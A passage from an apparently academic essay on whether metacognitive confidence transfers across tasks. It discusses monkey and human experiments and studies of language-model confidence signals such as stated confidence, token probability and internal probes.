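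This is good evidence against C, and against most explanations that rely on public cues. It is much less of a problem for Carruthers and Williams, because they think a monkey needs only to have a memory, not to monitor it. Carruthers says such a monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever picture it has in mind. If the image is vivid, the monkey expects to find the match and takes the test. If it has faded, no choice looks promising. The image is a private cue, since nobody else can see it, but it represents a picture on a screen.

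They explain the search for information in a similar way. In their view, curiosity is an attitude to a question about the world, such as where the food is. An animal becomes curious when it fails to recognise or recall something, but it doesn't have to represent that failure. They propose testing this by having people search for information while also rating their confidence in something else. If searching requires metacognition, rating confidence should interfere with it more than an equally difficult task of another kind would, but they predict that it won't.

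Hampton described several ways in which a monkey might check its memory, and two of them bear on this disagreement. The monkey might call up the image and respond to how vivid it is, as Carruthers supposes. Or it might have a kind of flag that indicates that a memory is present but not what it is of. A monkey that used only the flag would have no X to put into Carruthers's rule. People seem to have something like this when a name is on the tip of their tongue and they are sure they know it. If a monkey could accept the right tests before it could recall anything about the picture, its choices would be much harder to explain as the result of a belief about the screen.

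### Whether reading your own hesitation counts

Suppose a monkey uses its own slowness, as C does. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, describes such an animal as reading its body and not its mind, because it observes itself hesitating and presses the third key. Comstock thinks this could explain the early experiments but that later ones ruled it out. That conclusion is too strong for designs that only delayed the feedback, because a monkey could have learned in its ordinary training that hesitation is associated with timeouts. Designs that ask for a choice before the test are much better protected against this explanation.

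Other researchers don't think using such cues disqualifies an animal. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, point out that people's confidence also depends on how long they took to answer and how easily the answer came to mind. It even depends on print size. In a 2008 study by Rhodes and Castel, people thought they would remember words in large type better than words in small type, but they didn't.

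Monkeys have a similar illusion. Ferrigno and colleagues trained monkeys to bet on a picture-matching task with dark grey drawings, then made half of the drawings black and half pale grey. The monkeys bet high slightly more often on the black ones, although they were no more accurate on them. The monkeys also bet higher on complex or unusual pictures.

Ferrigno and colleagues argue that simple reward learning can't explain the illusion, because it made the monkeys lose tokens. This argument is weaker than it seems, because complex and unusual pictures were easier to match. Monkeys could have learned from rewards to bet on pictures that stood out, and then done the same with black drawings where it didn't help. The comparison with people is more persuasive. If using a rough cue meant that a judgment wasn't metacognitive, a lot of ordinary human confidence wouldn't be metacognitive either.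 Ferrigno and colleagues conclude that metacognition is not all-or-nothing, and the philosopher Proust (2019) similarly holds that animals can have a nonverbal form of it.

This is partly right, because C's rule is about C, or at least about its behaviour, whereas A's table is about circles. C would also meet Hampton's broad definition of metacognition, which allows any mechanism. But hesitation is an effect of being unsure, and an animal can respond to the effect without connecting it to the cause. A person who thinks "that took me ages, so I've probably got it wrong" does connect them. She could draw the same conclusion about a friend who took ages. Carruthers and Williams think all human metacognition works in roughly this way.

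An experiment could distinguish her from C by adding a delay with an obvious outside cause. Suppose the touchscreen sometimes visibly freezes for a second. Someone who treats slowness as a sign of doubt should ignore the extra second, because it has nothing to do with how hard the question was, but C would decline anyway.

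## How a signal can be about the self without transferring

A signal can be about the self and still fail to transfer, just as a good sense of risk can transfer without being about the self. Suppose a monkey has Hampton's flag for the presence of a memory, but the flag works only for pictures. The monkey can use it to decline memory tests that it would fail. When the monkey has to find the brightest square instead, it has no stored picture to check, so it declines easy and hard trials equally often. It fails the transfer test, even though it was responding to the state of its own memory on the memory task.

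A driver can't learn anything about her tyres from the fuel gauge, but the gauge still measures something in her own car. A weather forecast is useful to every driver and isn't about anyone's car. How widely a signal is useful and what it is about are different properties, and they can combine in any way:

| | Useful on one kind of task | Useful on many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| About the world | Agent A's table of circle sizes | A general sense of which choices are risky |
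| About the self | A monitor of picture memory | Agent B's estimate of its own chance of success |

Carruthers might deny that the monkey's flag is about its memory, so a human example is less open to dispute. A woman may be good at judging when she has forgotten a name but have no idea which of her sums are wrong. When she says "I've forgotten his name", she is still talking about her own memory.

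A defender of the constitutive reading could require less, for instance only that the person's judgment work for new names. But she might be able to tell whether she still knows one particular poem by heart, and be very bad at predicting whether she could recite any other. Her ability would be very narrow, but her judgment would still be about herself. These cases contradict the strengthened premise 3, which says that a signal of one's own uncertainty must work on a new task.

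### A model of self-evaluation within one task

In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, the observer used the same evidence $x$ to choose an answer and to work out its confidence. Such an observer can never be less than 50% confident on a two-choice task, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have changed its choice. Yet people often realise they have pressed the wrong key as soon as they press it.

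Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, proposed a model that allows for this. Suppose some dots are moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The model works like this:

1. The motion produces a noisy sample, $X_{act}$, and the person presses "right" if it is positive and "left" if it isn't.
2. The motion also produces a second noisy sample, $X_{conf}$, which is correlated with the first.
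3. The part of the person that works out confidence has access to $X_{conf}$ and to the response $a$, but not to $X_{act}$.
4. It combines these with its beliefs about how noisy the two samples are and how closely they are correlated.

By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(d\mid X_{conf},a)\propto P(X_{conf}\mid d)\,P(a\mid X_{conf},d).$$

The factor $P(X_{conf}\mid d)$ is about the dots. The factor $P(a\mid X_{conf},d)$ is the probability that the person would have pressed that key if the dots were moving in direction $d$. This probability depends on how good she is at the task.

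Suppose the two samples each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. If $X_{conf}$ is 0, it gives no information about the dots, but confidence is still 69% because the person is usually right. If $X_{conf}$ is −1, that sample alone makes "left" 88% likely. Her confidence is then 92% if she pressed "left" and 34% if she pressed "right", which means she thinks she probably made a mistake. The 34% is still higher than the 12% that $X_{conf}$ alone would suggest, because she may have had better evidence when she chose.

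The chance that her answer is correct still equals the chance that the dots are moving the way she answered. But here she calculates it by using her own response as evidence and taking her own reliability into account. This makes the calculation a much better candidate for self-evaluation than one from $x$ alone. Fleming and Daw point out that she would use the same calculation to judge somebody else's answer as she uses here to judge her own.

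Every quantity in the model belongs to a single task, so the calculation could fail on another. Suppose she now has to judge sounds, and no second sample from hearing reaches the part that works out confidence. That part has only the response and the belief that responses are right 84% of the time, so her confidence is 84% on every trial and its AUC is 0.5. Or suppose the second sample is available, but the noise in her decisions has gone up to 1.5 and her beliefs about it haven't changed. When $X_{conf}$ is 0, her confidence should now be 53%, but it stays at 69%. In both cases she is still making an inference about her own performance, though a poor one.

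Fleming and Daw think the brain should combine evidence and actions in a way that is "flexible and domain-general", because people can answer a sound with an eye movement and a picture with a hand movement. This is a good reason to expect transfer in people, but Fleming and Daw's definition of second-order confidence doesn't require it.

Some evidence suggests that people use their own actions in this way. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people saw a word and decided whether it was the solution to an anagram. Confidence ratings given after the decision distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given between seeing the word and deciding. Extra time to think may explain this difference, but it can't easily explain an earlier result from Fleming's group, who used magnetic pulses to stimulate the premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements. When the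 pulse favoured a different action from the one people took, they were less confident in their correct answers, although they were just as accurate.

### Macaques that wait for a reward

If monitoring is narrow, an animal's ability to monitor its perception might have little to do with its ability to monitor its memory. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this in four macaques. In the perception task, a monkey chose the sharper or the blurrier of two pictures. In the memory task, it watched a four-second video, then chose which of two frames had come earlier. To get water for a correct answer, it had to keep its hand on the chosen picture for an unpredictable time, between about 5 and 11 seconds. A monkey that doubted its answer could let go and start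 another trial, so the experimenters measured confidence by waiting time.

All four monkeys waited more persistently after correct answers on both tasks. Slow answers were more often wrong, but waiting time was unrelated to response time, so the monkeys don't seem to have relied on hesitation as agent C does.

For each day of testing, Cai and colleagues calculated the monkey's metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Across 80 pairs of days, accuracy on one task correlated with accuracy on the other (*r* = 0.27), but efficiency did not (*r* = 0.11, *p* = 0.32). They concluded that macaque metacognition is highly domain-specific.

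The correlation is weak support for this. The monkeys did one task for 20 days and the other for a separate 20 days, so each pair combines days that were weeks apart. This comparison could not show whether a monkey's self-monitoring was worse on days when it was tired. It could still pick up stable differences between monkeys, but there were only four of them. Even if all 80 pairs were independent, the data would be compatible with any correlation between about −0.11 and 0.33, a range that includes the correlation for accuracy.

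A correlation also measures something different from a transfer test. If every monkey had an efficiency of 0.8 on both tasks, apart from random error, the correlation would be zero, but confidence would work well on both. Cai and colleagues say that their monkeys generalized between memory and perception. The monkeys had learned to wait while choosing between a white rectangle and a yellow one, so using waiting time on harder tasks was a transfer of sorts. But the experimenters compared the first ten days with the second ten and didn't analyse the first session separately, so the monkeys may have learned when waiting was worthwhile on each task.

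In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues applied single magnetic pulses to part of the right prefrontal cortex in two of the monkeys. When the pulse came 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, efficiency fell in both animals. They stopped waiting longer after correct answers than after errors, although their accuracy, response times and average waiting times did not change. Neither a pulse 100 milliseconds after the choice nor a sham pulse with the coil turned away had this effect.

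This is good evidence that confidence depends on something partly separate from the choice, as in Fleming and Daw's model. After the effective pulses, the monkeys also began to wait less when they had answered slowly. Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have used hesitation as a cue instead when their usual signal was disrupted. But this experiment included only the perception task, so it can't show whether the region serves perception alone. Cai and colleagues think its role might be general.

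Experimenters would need to disrupt one ability and leave the other intact to show that the two are separate. *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory* (Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) reviews some results of this kind in people. Patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex had lower metacognitive efficiency than other people on a perception task but not on a memory task. Magnetic stimulation of the precuneus affected efficiency for memory but not for perception. Yet the precuneus was one of the regions where Morales and colleagues found a confidence signal common to both kinds of task. A region can apparently carry a general signal and still matter more for one task than for another.

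### How much ability people share across tasks

Larger studies of people have found more overlap. In the preregistered study *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) tested metacognition in perception, memory for recent events and general knowledge. They found that up to 15–20% of the variation in metacognition was shared between tasks, a correlation of about 0.4. The lowest correlation was between trivia tasks on nutrition and global economics, even though the two tasks looked alike and were equally difficult. The ability to tell when one is wrong may therefore not carry over from one subject to another, even when the tasks are similar.

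These correlations can overstate or understate how much the tasks rely on a common monitor. Mazancieux and colleagues warn that mood, attention or motivation could affect performance and confidence on every task, which would make separate monitors look like one. Correlations can also be low because estimates of efficiency are unreliable. The format of the tasks may matter too. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, note that of two earlier studies, only one found a correlation between perception and memory, and only that one had people choose between two alternatives on both tasks.

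Mazancieux and colleagues found no evidence for the strongest form of generality, in which one mechanism monitors every domain. If they are right, a definition of metacognition that required a monitor to work in every domain might exclude humans.

### Whether training transfers

Training gives a more direct test, because experimenters can improve people's confidence judgments on one task and see whether their judgments on another improve too. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, did this with 61 people online. In the perception task, participants picked the brighter of two images, and in the memory task they picked the one they had seen before. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Everyone did a first session on both tasks, then eight training sessions of 270 trials on perception only,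 then a final session on both.

During training, 29 people earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and 32 controls earned points for the difficulty of the trials they could manage. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 75%. Calibration improved only in the trained group, and by about as much on the memory task as on the perception task. The data favoured a model of equal improvement on the two tasks over one of unequal improvement by about ten to one.

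At first sight this is impressive transfer, but the scoring rule suggests a less interesting explanation. The experimenters converted the four ratings into probabilities $p$ of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the score on each trial was

$$1-(\text{accuracy}-p)^2,$$

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 75% accuracy, someone who always chose a rating of 2 would average 0.64, and someone who always chose 3 would average 0.81. Neither of them would be distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Even a pure guess is right half the time, so a rating of 1 or 2 never scores better on average than 3 unless the person thinks she has probably made a mistake. Participants could therefore have improved just by learning to use higher numbers, and the same lesson would have helped them on the memory task.

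The trained group did learn something like this, since their average confidence jumped in the first training session and stayed high. Efficiency rose more slowly over all eight sessions, and Carpenter and colleagues showed with simulations that higher ratings alone would not have increased it. So the trained group may also have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But when Carpenter and colleagues analyzed efficiency by itself, the results were inconclusive about whether the gain extended to memory.

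*Metacognitive improvement* (Rouy and colleagues, 2022) questioned whether there had been a gain at all. The first session had offered no reward for good confidence judgments, so people may have tried harder later. The reward scheme was also inconsistent with the instructions for the confidence scale. This might mislead people, because "very low confidence" sounds like the right label for a guess, but the scoring rule treated it as certainty of an error. Rouy and colleagues corrected both problems in a preregistered replication and found moderate evidence that training had no effect on metacognitive performance.

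*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports a similar pattern in 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. The feedback improved their calibration, but even after seven days they were no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. This isn't a direct replication, because the feedback was about their answers, not their confidence. But it fits the idea that people quickly learn how high their ratings should be, and that knowing which answers are wrong is much harder to teach.

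There is currently no solid evidence on whether better self-monitoring transfers from perception to memory, because it isn't clear that training improved self-monitoring.

### Feelings about how a task is going

Proust's theory of metacognition makes narrow monitoring unsurprising. She argues in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* that animals and young children can monitor their own cognition without representing their mental states as mental states. The brain picks up cues about how its processing is going, such as how long an answer takes to come or how many alternatives come to mind. These cues produce a feeling of ease or doubt, which guides a decision, such as whether to decline.

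The brain learns from experience how much to rely on each cue. On Proust's account, an agent must learn roughly how often it succeeds at a given type of task, and then how to adjust its confidence on each trial. It must also learn how much confidence it needs before acting, which depends on the rewards. Which cues it uses depends on the task. We should therefore expect an animal to need practice before its confidence is accurate on a new kind of task, even if some cues, such as slowness, are useful immediately. The weak early transfer in Brown's monkeys would be consistent with this view.

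So Proust doesn't require transfer, but she does require a kind of flexibility. Carruthers complains that control and monitoring are too easy to find, for instance in the systems that guide our movements. Proust replies that those systems work automatically, whereas a feeling of doubt is conscious and the agent can act on it or ignore it. She also requires metacognition to serve a cognitive goal, such as remembering or finding something out. These conditions would probably exclude the cat classifier, because nothing suggests that it has feelings or goals. But they replace transfer, which is easy to test, with conscious feeling, which is very hard to test. Proust's case for conscious feelings in animals rests mainly on similarities to humans in behaviour and brain structure, and neither shows directly that a monkey feels unsure.

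Proust's evidence from infants, for example, comes from a single task. Goupil and Kouider (2016) hid a toy in one of two boxes while infants aged 12 and 18 months watched. After a delay, the infants pointed to a box and then searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could measure how long each infant kept looking. Proust argues that if persistence depended only on the strength of the memory, it should have varied only with the delay, but it also depended on whether the infant had pointed to the right box. This isn't decisive, because memories can differ in strength after the same delay. An infant with a stronger memory would probably both point correctly and search for longer, and might do so just because they were surer that the toy was there.

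### Telling a narrow monitor from a stimulus rule

A defender of the transfer test can grant that narrow monitors are possible but reply that we have no way to recognise one. A monkey that declines memory tests after long delays may be responding to its memory or to the delay, and failure on a new task would fit both explanations.

Experimenters have some ways around this difficulty that don't need a second task. Proust describes an experiment by Kepecs and colleagues in which rats classified mixtures of odours and then waited for a reward. For the same mixture, the rats' willingness to wait depended on whether they had chosen correctly. A table of odours like agent A's can't explain this, because it would give the same response to the same odour every time, but a rule about how the mixture smelled on that trial still could. Offering the choice before a memory test, with the delay held constant,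 would rule out more explanations.

The reply also supports only the evidential reading. If two explanations predict the same choices, we may not know which is true, but one of them still is. Once we allow for narrow monitors, failure to transfer is also weaker evidence against self-monitoring. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of following a stimulus rule, a 25% chance of having a broad self-monitor and a 25% chance of having a narrow one, and that it will transfer with a probability of 60% if its monitor is broad and 10% otherwise. If it transfers, the chance that it monitors itself rises from 50% to 78%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 42%, compared with 31% in the earlier example, where every self-monitor was broad. Whatever the result, a stimulus rule remains twice as likely as a narrow monitor.

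The defender could reserve the word "metacognition" for monitors that transfer, because those are the ones experimenters can detect, and scientists often define things by how they measure them. But C would then qualify, while the woman who knows when she has forgotten a name might not.

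## Whether confidence trained in language models transfers

A monkey's result on a new task is hard to interpret because nobody can be sure what the monkey learned beforehand, as with the delays in Brown's memory task. With a language model, experimenters can choose which questions they use to train its confidence and then test it on any task.

Experimenters can also prevent a language model from learning during the test. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, change only when someone trains it. If the experimenters leave the weights alone and start a fresh prompt for each question, the thousandth question on a new task is as good a test of immediate transfer as the first, whereas Brown had to rely on a single session.

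This control is incomplete because a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before anyone trains its confidence. That text includes trivia, arithmetic and people saying how sure they are, so a "new" task is new only to the confidence training. This prior learning suits a transfer test, which needs a subject that is already good at the easy questions, but the model may also have learned something about which questions people find hard.

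### Three signals of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can look for its confidence in three places:

- *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- *Token probability* is how probable the model found the words of its own answer, usually averaged on a log scale.
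- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right.

These signals can disagree. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B about 7,000 trivia questions, recorded its stated confidence, then showed it its own answers and asked whether they were correct. Stated confidence and token probability predicted about equally well whether an answer was right, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76. But among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would later reject (AUC 0.48), while stated confidence did (0.74) and a probe did much better (0.96). This fits Fleming and Daw's model, in which a second sample of evidence can reveal an error. It also means that when one signal fails to transfer, another in the same model might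 succeed.

Another problem with stated confidence is that models mostly repeat a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that each of six models gave one of its three most common numbers at least 78% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of questions but got only 79% of those right. All six models had a better ratio of meta-d′ to d′ when the scale ran from 0 to 20 rather than 0 to 100. Poor stated confidence on a new task could therefore be partly due to the scale.

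### A signal trained on trivia

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the transfer test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added an extra output to a language model, called P(IK) for "I know", and trained the whole model to use it to predict, before answering a question, its chance of getting the answer right. To find the correct value for each trivia question, they had the model answer it 30 times and counted how often it was right.

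The table gives the AUC of P(IK) for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of multi-step school maths problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

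The first column shows some transfer to new domains on every task, although most of it is weak. The arithmetic result stands out, but arithmetic may be the easiest case because hard sums tend to look hard. In the second column, only GSM8K is still a new task, so its rise from 0.62 to 0.75 is the evidence that more varied training helped transfer. The other rises came from training on the task itself.

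Calibration transferred much less well. Kadavath and colleagues measured it partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). A system that always said 50% would score 0.25. After trivia training, P(IK) scored 0.43 on predicting the last word of a passage, because it was low for almost every passage. A model that answered only when P(IK) was above 50% would therefore decline to answer for nearly all of them. On GSM8K, training on all four tasks replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

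P(IK) also responded to information that the training hadn't covered. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. If the model had relied on a fixed list of hard topics, its estimate would have stayed the same. But an outside observer could also see the article, so the model could have changed its estimate without a private cue.

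*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence and found that it stayed somewhat calibrated on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. The training set the same target confidence for every question of a given type, so a model could do well in training by recognising the type.

### Numbers and comparisons

A more recent experiment avoids this weakness and also tests whether confidence transfers between two ways of expressing it. In October 2025, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, first posted the study, which they have since revised. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer. They built the targets from the model's own behaviour:

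1. The model answered each training question ten times, and its consistency was the share of answers that matched the most common one.
2. The experimenters worked out how often the most common answer was right at each level of consistency. On hard multiple-choice questions, a consistency of 8 out of 10 might mean an accuracy of only 35%.
3. They used that accuracy as the target confidence, with up to 0.05 of random noise added or subtracted so that the model wouldn't memorise a few values.

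In a separate comparison task, the model saw two questions and picked the one it was more likely to get right. The target was the question with the higher consistency. The task resembles the experiments in which de Gardelle and Mamassian had people choose the judgment they were more confident in.

The training questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. On new questions from the same sets, numeric training raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUC from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K, from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.75 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. Its accuracy barely changed, so the gains didn't come from better answers. This is the smallest grade of transfer, to new stimuli in the same task.

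The experimenters then tested on three sets held out of training: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medicine), and LegalBench. The table gives the AUC of GPT-4.1-mini's numeric confidence after training on all three original sets.

| Test set | Before training | Numbers only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
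| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Numeric training helped on all three new sets, by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 on the original sets. But all three were multiple choice, like MMLU-Pro, which already includes questions on law and health. I would class this as transfer to a new task of the same kind, a much smaller step than Brown's monkeys made from pictures to memories.

Calibration improved greatly on the original sets. On GSM8K, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The initial gap was so large partly because the experimenters had removed many of the questions that the model answered the same way every time. The remaining questions were unusually hard, but the model habitually reported 85% to 95% confidence. The experimenters kept every question in TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA. Training widened the gap on TruthfulQA from 0.10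 to 0.18 and narrowed it on MetaMedQA from 0.23 to 0.18.

Training on either format did not reliably transfer to the other. Comparison training did not improve numeric confidence, as the table shows. Numeric training made the model slightly worse at picking the question with the higher consistency. It also did not help overall with picking the question that the model would get right, although performance on this measure rose from 0.66 to 0.74 for medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 for law. Llama also showed no reliable transfer.

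Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned the two formats as "distinct metacognitive routines" rather than as two expressions of one signal. If so, this resembles Nicholson and colleagues' finding that people's use of the decline arrow hardly predicted the quality of their confidence judgments.

A simpler possibility is that the model learned to report a signal that appears only after it answers. In the numeric task, the model wrote its answer and then its confidence, but in the comparison it had to choose a question before answering either, so the signal would not yet have been available. In the models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the signal that drives stated confidence appears at the first token after the answer. Brown's monkeys also did worse when they had to choose before the test. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could let the model answer both questions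 first and then ask which answer is more likely to be right.

### Whether probes carry over

A probe avoids the problem of format because the model doesn't have to report anything. In the simplest kind, researchers record the model's internal activity at one layer as a long list of numbers, $h$. They average $h$ over questions the model gets right, which gives $\mu_R$, and over questions it gets wrong, which gives $\mu_W$. The difference between the averages is a direction, $w = \mu_R - \mu_W$. If $m$ is the midpoint between the averages, the score for a new question is

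$$\frac{w\cdot(h-m)}{|w|},$$

and a higher score predicts success.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes like this on trivia in six models, using each model's activity just before it began to answer. For comparison, they trained an outside predictor that used only the question's text, and asked the models to state their confidence. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

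| Test questions | Probe | Outside predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training task) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

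The outside predictor behaves much as premise 4 says a stimulus rule should. It beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models, but on arithmetic it was at or below chance in nearly all of them. The probe kept working on arithmetic and on most of the factual questions, which is evidence that it had learned more than the wording of trivia questions. Its signal could still reflect the difficulty of the question rather than anything specific to the model. *Generalized Correctness Models*, for instance, describes a single 2025 system trained to predict whether answers from eight different models are correct.

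No method worked well on GSM8K. On the constitutive reading, this failure would mean that the probe's signal is not metacognition even on trivia, where the probe works. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning through a problem rely on different internal checks. Another possibility is that the model had little information about whether it would succeed before it started working, just as a student may not know whether she can solve a problem until she tries. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a probe for abandoning unpromising reasoning transferred in both directions between GSM8K and olympiad problems. So there is a usable signal in mathematics, at least for transfer to tasks of the same kind.

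The geometry helps explain why a probe can fail on a task where the model has a signal. Let $v$ be the direction for the new task, and $\theta$ the angle between $v$ and $w$. On average, the old probe scores right answers higher than wrong ones by $|v|\cos\theta$, compared with $|v|$ for a probe trained on the new task. If the directions are at right angles, the old probe gives right and wrong answers the same average score. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and offers this as the reason for an earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues that probes transfer between similar tasks but fail between very different ones.

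*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of failed transfer. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, so they tended to score wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, which shows that the models did have a signal for the new task.

However, Cho and colleagues gave the models answers from the datasets instead of letting them produce their own. Their probes detect a fact about the world, namely whether an answer is correct, regardless of who gave it. The same is true of the probes in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), although they transferred well. After training on true and false statements about cities, they judged negated statements about Spanish translations with 96% and 99% accuracy in two Llama models. A classifier given only the wording was right 50% of the time.

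How a model was trained may also affect whether a probe for its own answers transfers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) moved probes between three sets of factual questions without refitting them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In small Qwen and Gemma models, transfer collapsed. Llama 3 training included a stage that taught the models to refuse questions they would otherwise get confidently wrong, and the published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no similar stage. Three models are too few to show that this stage caused the difference.

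### One general signal or several trained ones

Training on several tasks at once often restores transfer. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the average AUC on three other datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66. When they trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, it rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models, but it hardly rose in the older GPT-2 models.

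One explanation is that each dataset's direction combines one general signal, common to all the datasets, with a part specific to that dataset. A probe trained on one dataset learns both, and the specific part causes errors on other datasets. Training on three datasets partly cancels out the specific parts. Alternatively, the joint probe may have learned several separate signals, one of which happened to work on the fourth dataset. Erasing a common signal should impair detection on every dataset, whereas erasing one of several signals should impair it on only some. Cho and colleagues erased the signal but tested the effect only within the same dataset.

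The joint training by Steyvers and colleagues is harder to interpret because they trained both formats directly, so success in both could simply mean that the model learned two routines. Joint training improved numeric confidence on the new sets by 0.03 more than numeric training did, which suggests that the formats share something. Comparison examples alone did not improve numeric confidence on these sets, but they seem to have helped once the model also had numeric ones. However, if the joint model received both full training sets, it also saw more than twice as many examples, which could explain the gain. And in Llama, the score for picking the more consistent question was 0.69 after comparison training alone but 0.66 after joint training, which is a little surprising if both formats draw on the same signal.

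Liu and colleagues found no study that had tested whether metacognition in language models relies on one mechanism or several. Differences in performance between subjects can't answer this question, because a single signal can be much more useful in some subjects than in others. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) measured what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right was removed by knowing the token probability. In Gemma 2, the fraction was 0.28 for pop culture and 0.08 for science and technology. Science and technology was the weakest subject in all four models he tested, although the strongest varied.

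This wasn't a transfer test, since nobody had trained the signal on one subject and moved it to another. But it is a problem for the constitutive reading, which needs a rule for how well a signal must work in a new domain to count as having transferred. The numbers also depend on accurate marking. Cacioli withdrew an earlier ranking of the models after finding that his automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, often because they were inside longer sentences.

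A better test of joint training would use a format the model had never practised. Steyvers and colleagues suggest several, including declining to answer and detecting errors. Experimenters could train a model on numeric confidence ratings and confidence comparisons, freeze its weights, and then let it decline questions under several payoffs. If it adjusted its cut-off correctly each time, it would be much less likely to be relying on two separately trained routines. As with Brown's monkeys, varied training could still have taught it a broader rule about which questions look hard.

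## Tests that hold the task fixed and change who performs it

A rule for judging which questions look hard can be very accurate without using any information about who is answering them. Agent D, for example, has seen how thousands of people did on questions of every kind. For a new question, it estimates what share of those people would get it right and reports that share as its confidence in its own answer.

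Suppose half the questions on a test are easy ones that 90% of people get right, and the other half are hard ones that 30% get right. D, which does as well as the average person on both kinds, reports 90% confidence on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones. Its calibration is perfect, and its AUC is 0.81. If D judges difficulty as well in geometry as in history, its confidence will transfer from one to the other at once, even though it would report the same numbers if somebody else were taking the test.

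Transfer tests can't expose this because they change only the task. Experimenters have to keep the task the same and change who performs it. Suppose a second average person takes the same test and gets a different 30% of the hard questions right. If D is asked which of the two answered a hard question correctly when only one did, D can only guess. Agent B, which estimates its own chance of success, should do better. D's ratings transfer so well partly because they leave out everything peculiar to D, which shows that a signal can become more general by becoming less about the self.

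### What an informed observer could not know

Hampton's distinction between public and private cues suggests a test that compares a person's prediction of their own success with an observer's prediction of it. If the person's prediction is no more accurate than the observer's, it may depend entirely on public cues.

The comparison is too easy unless the observer knows the question, how the performer has done on similar questions, and how long the performer hesitated. D would only match such an observer.

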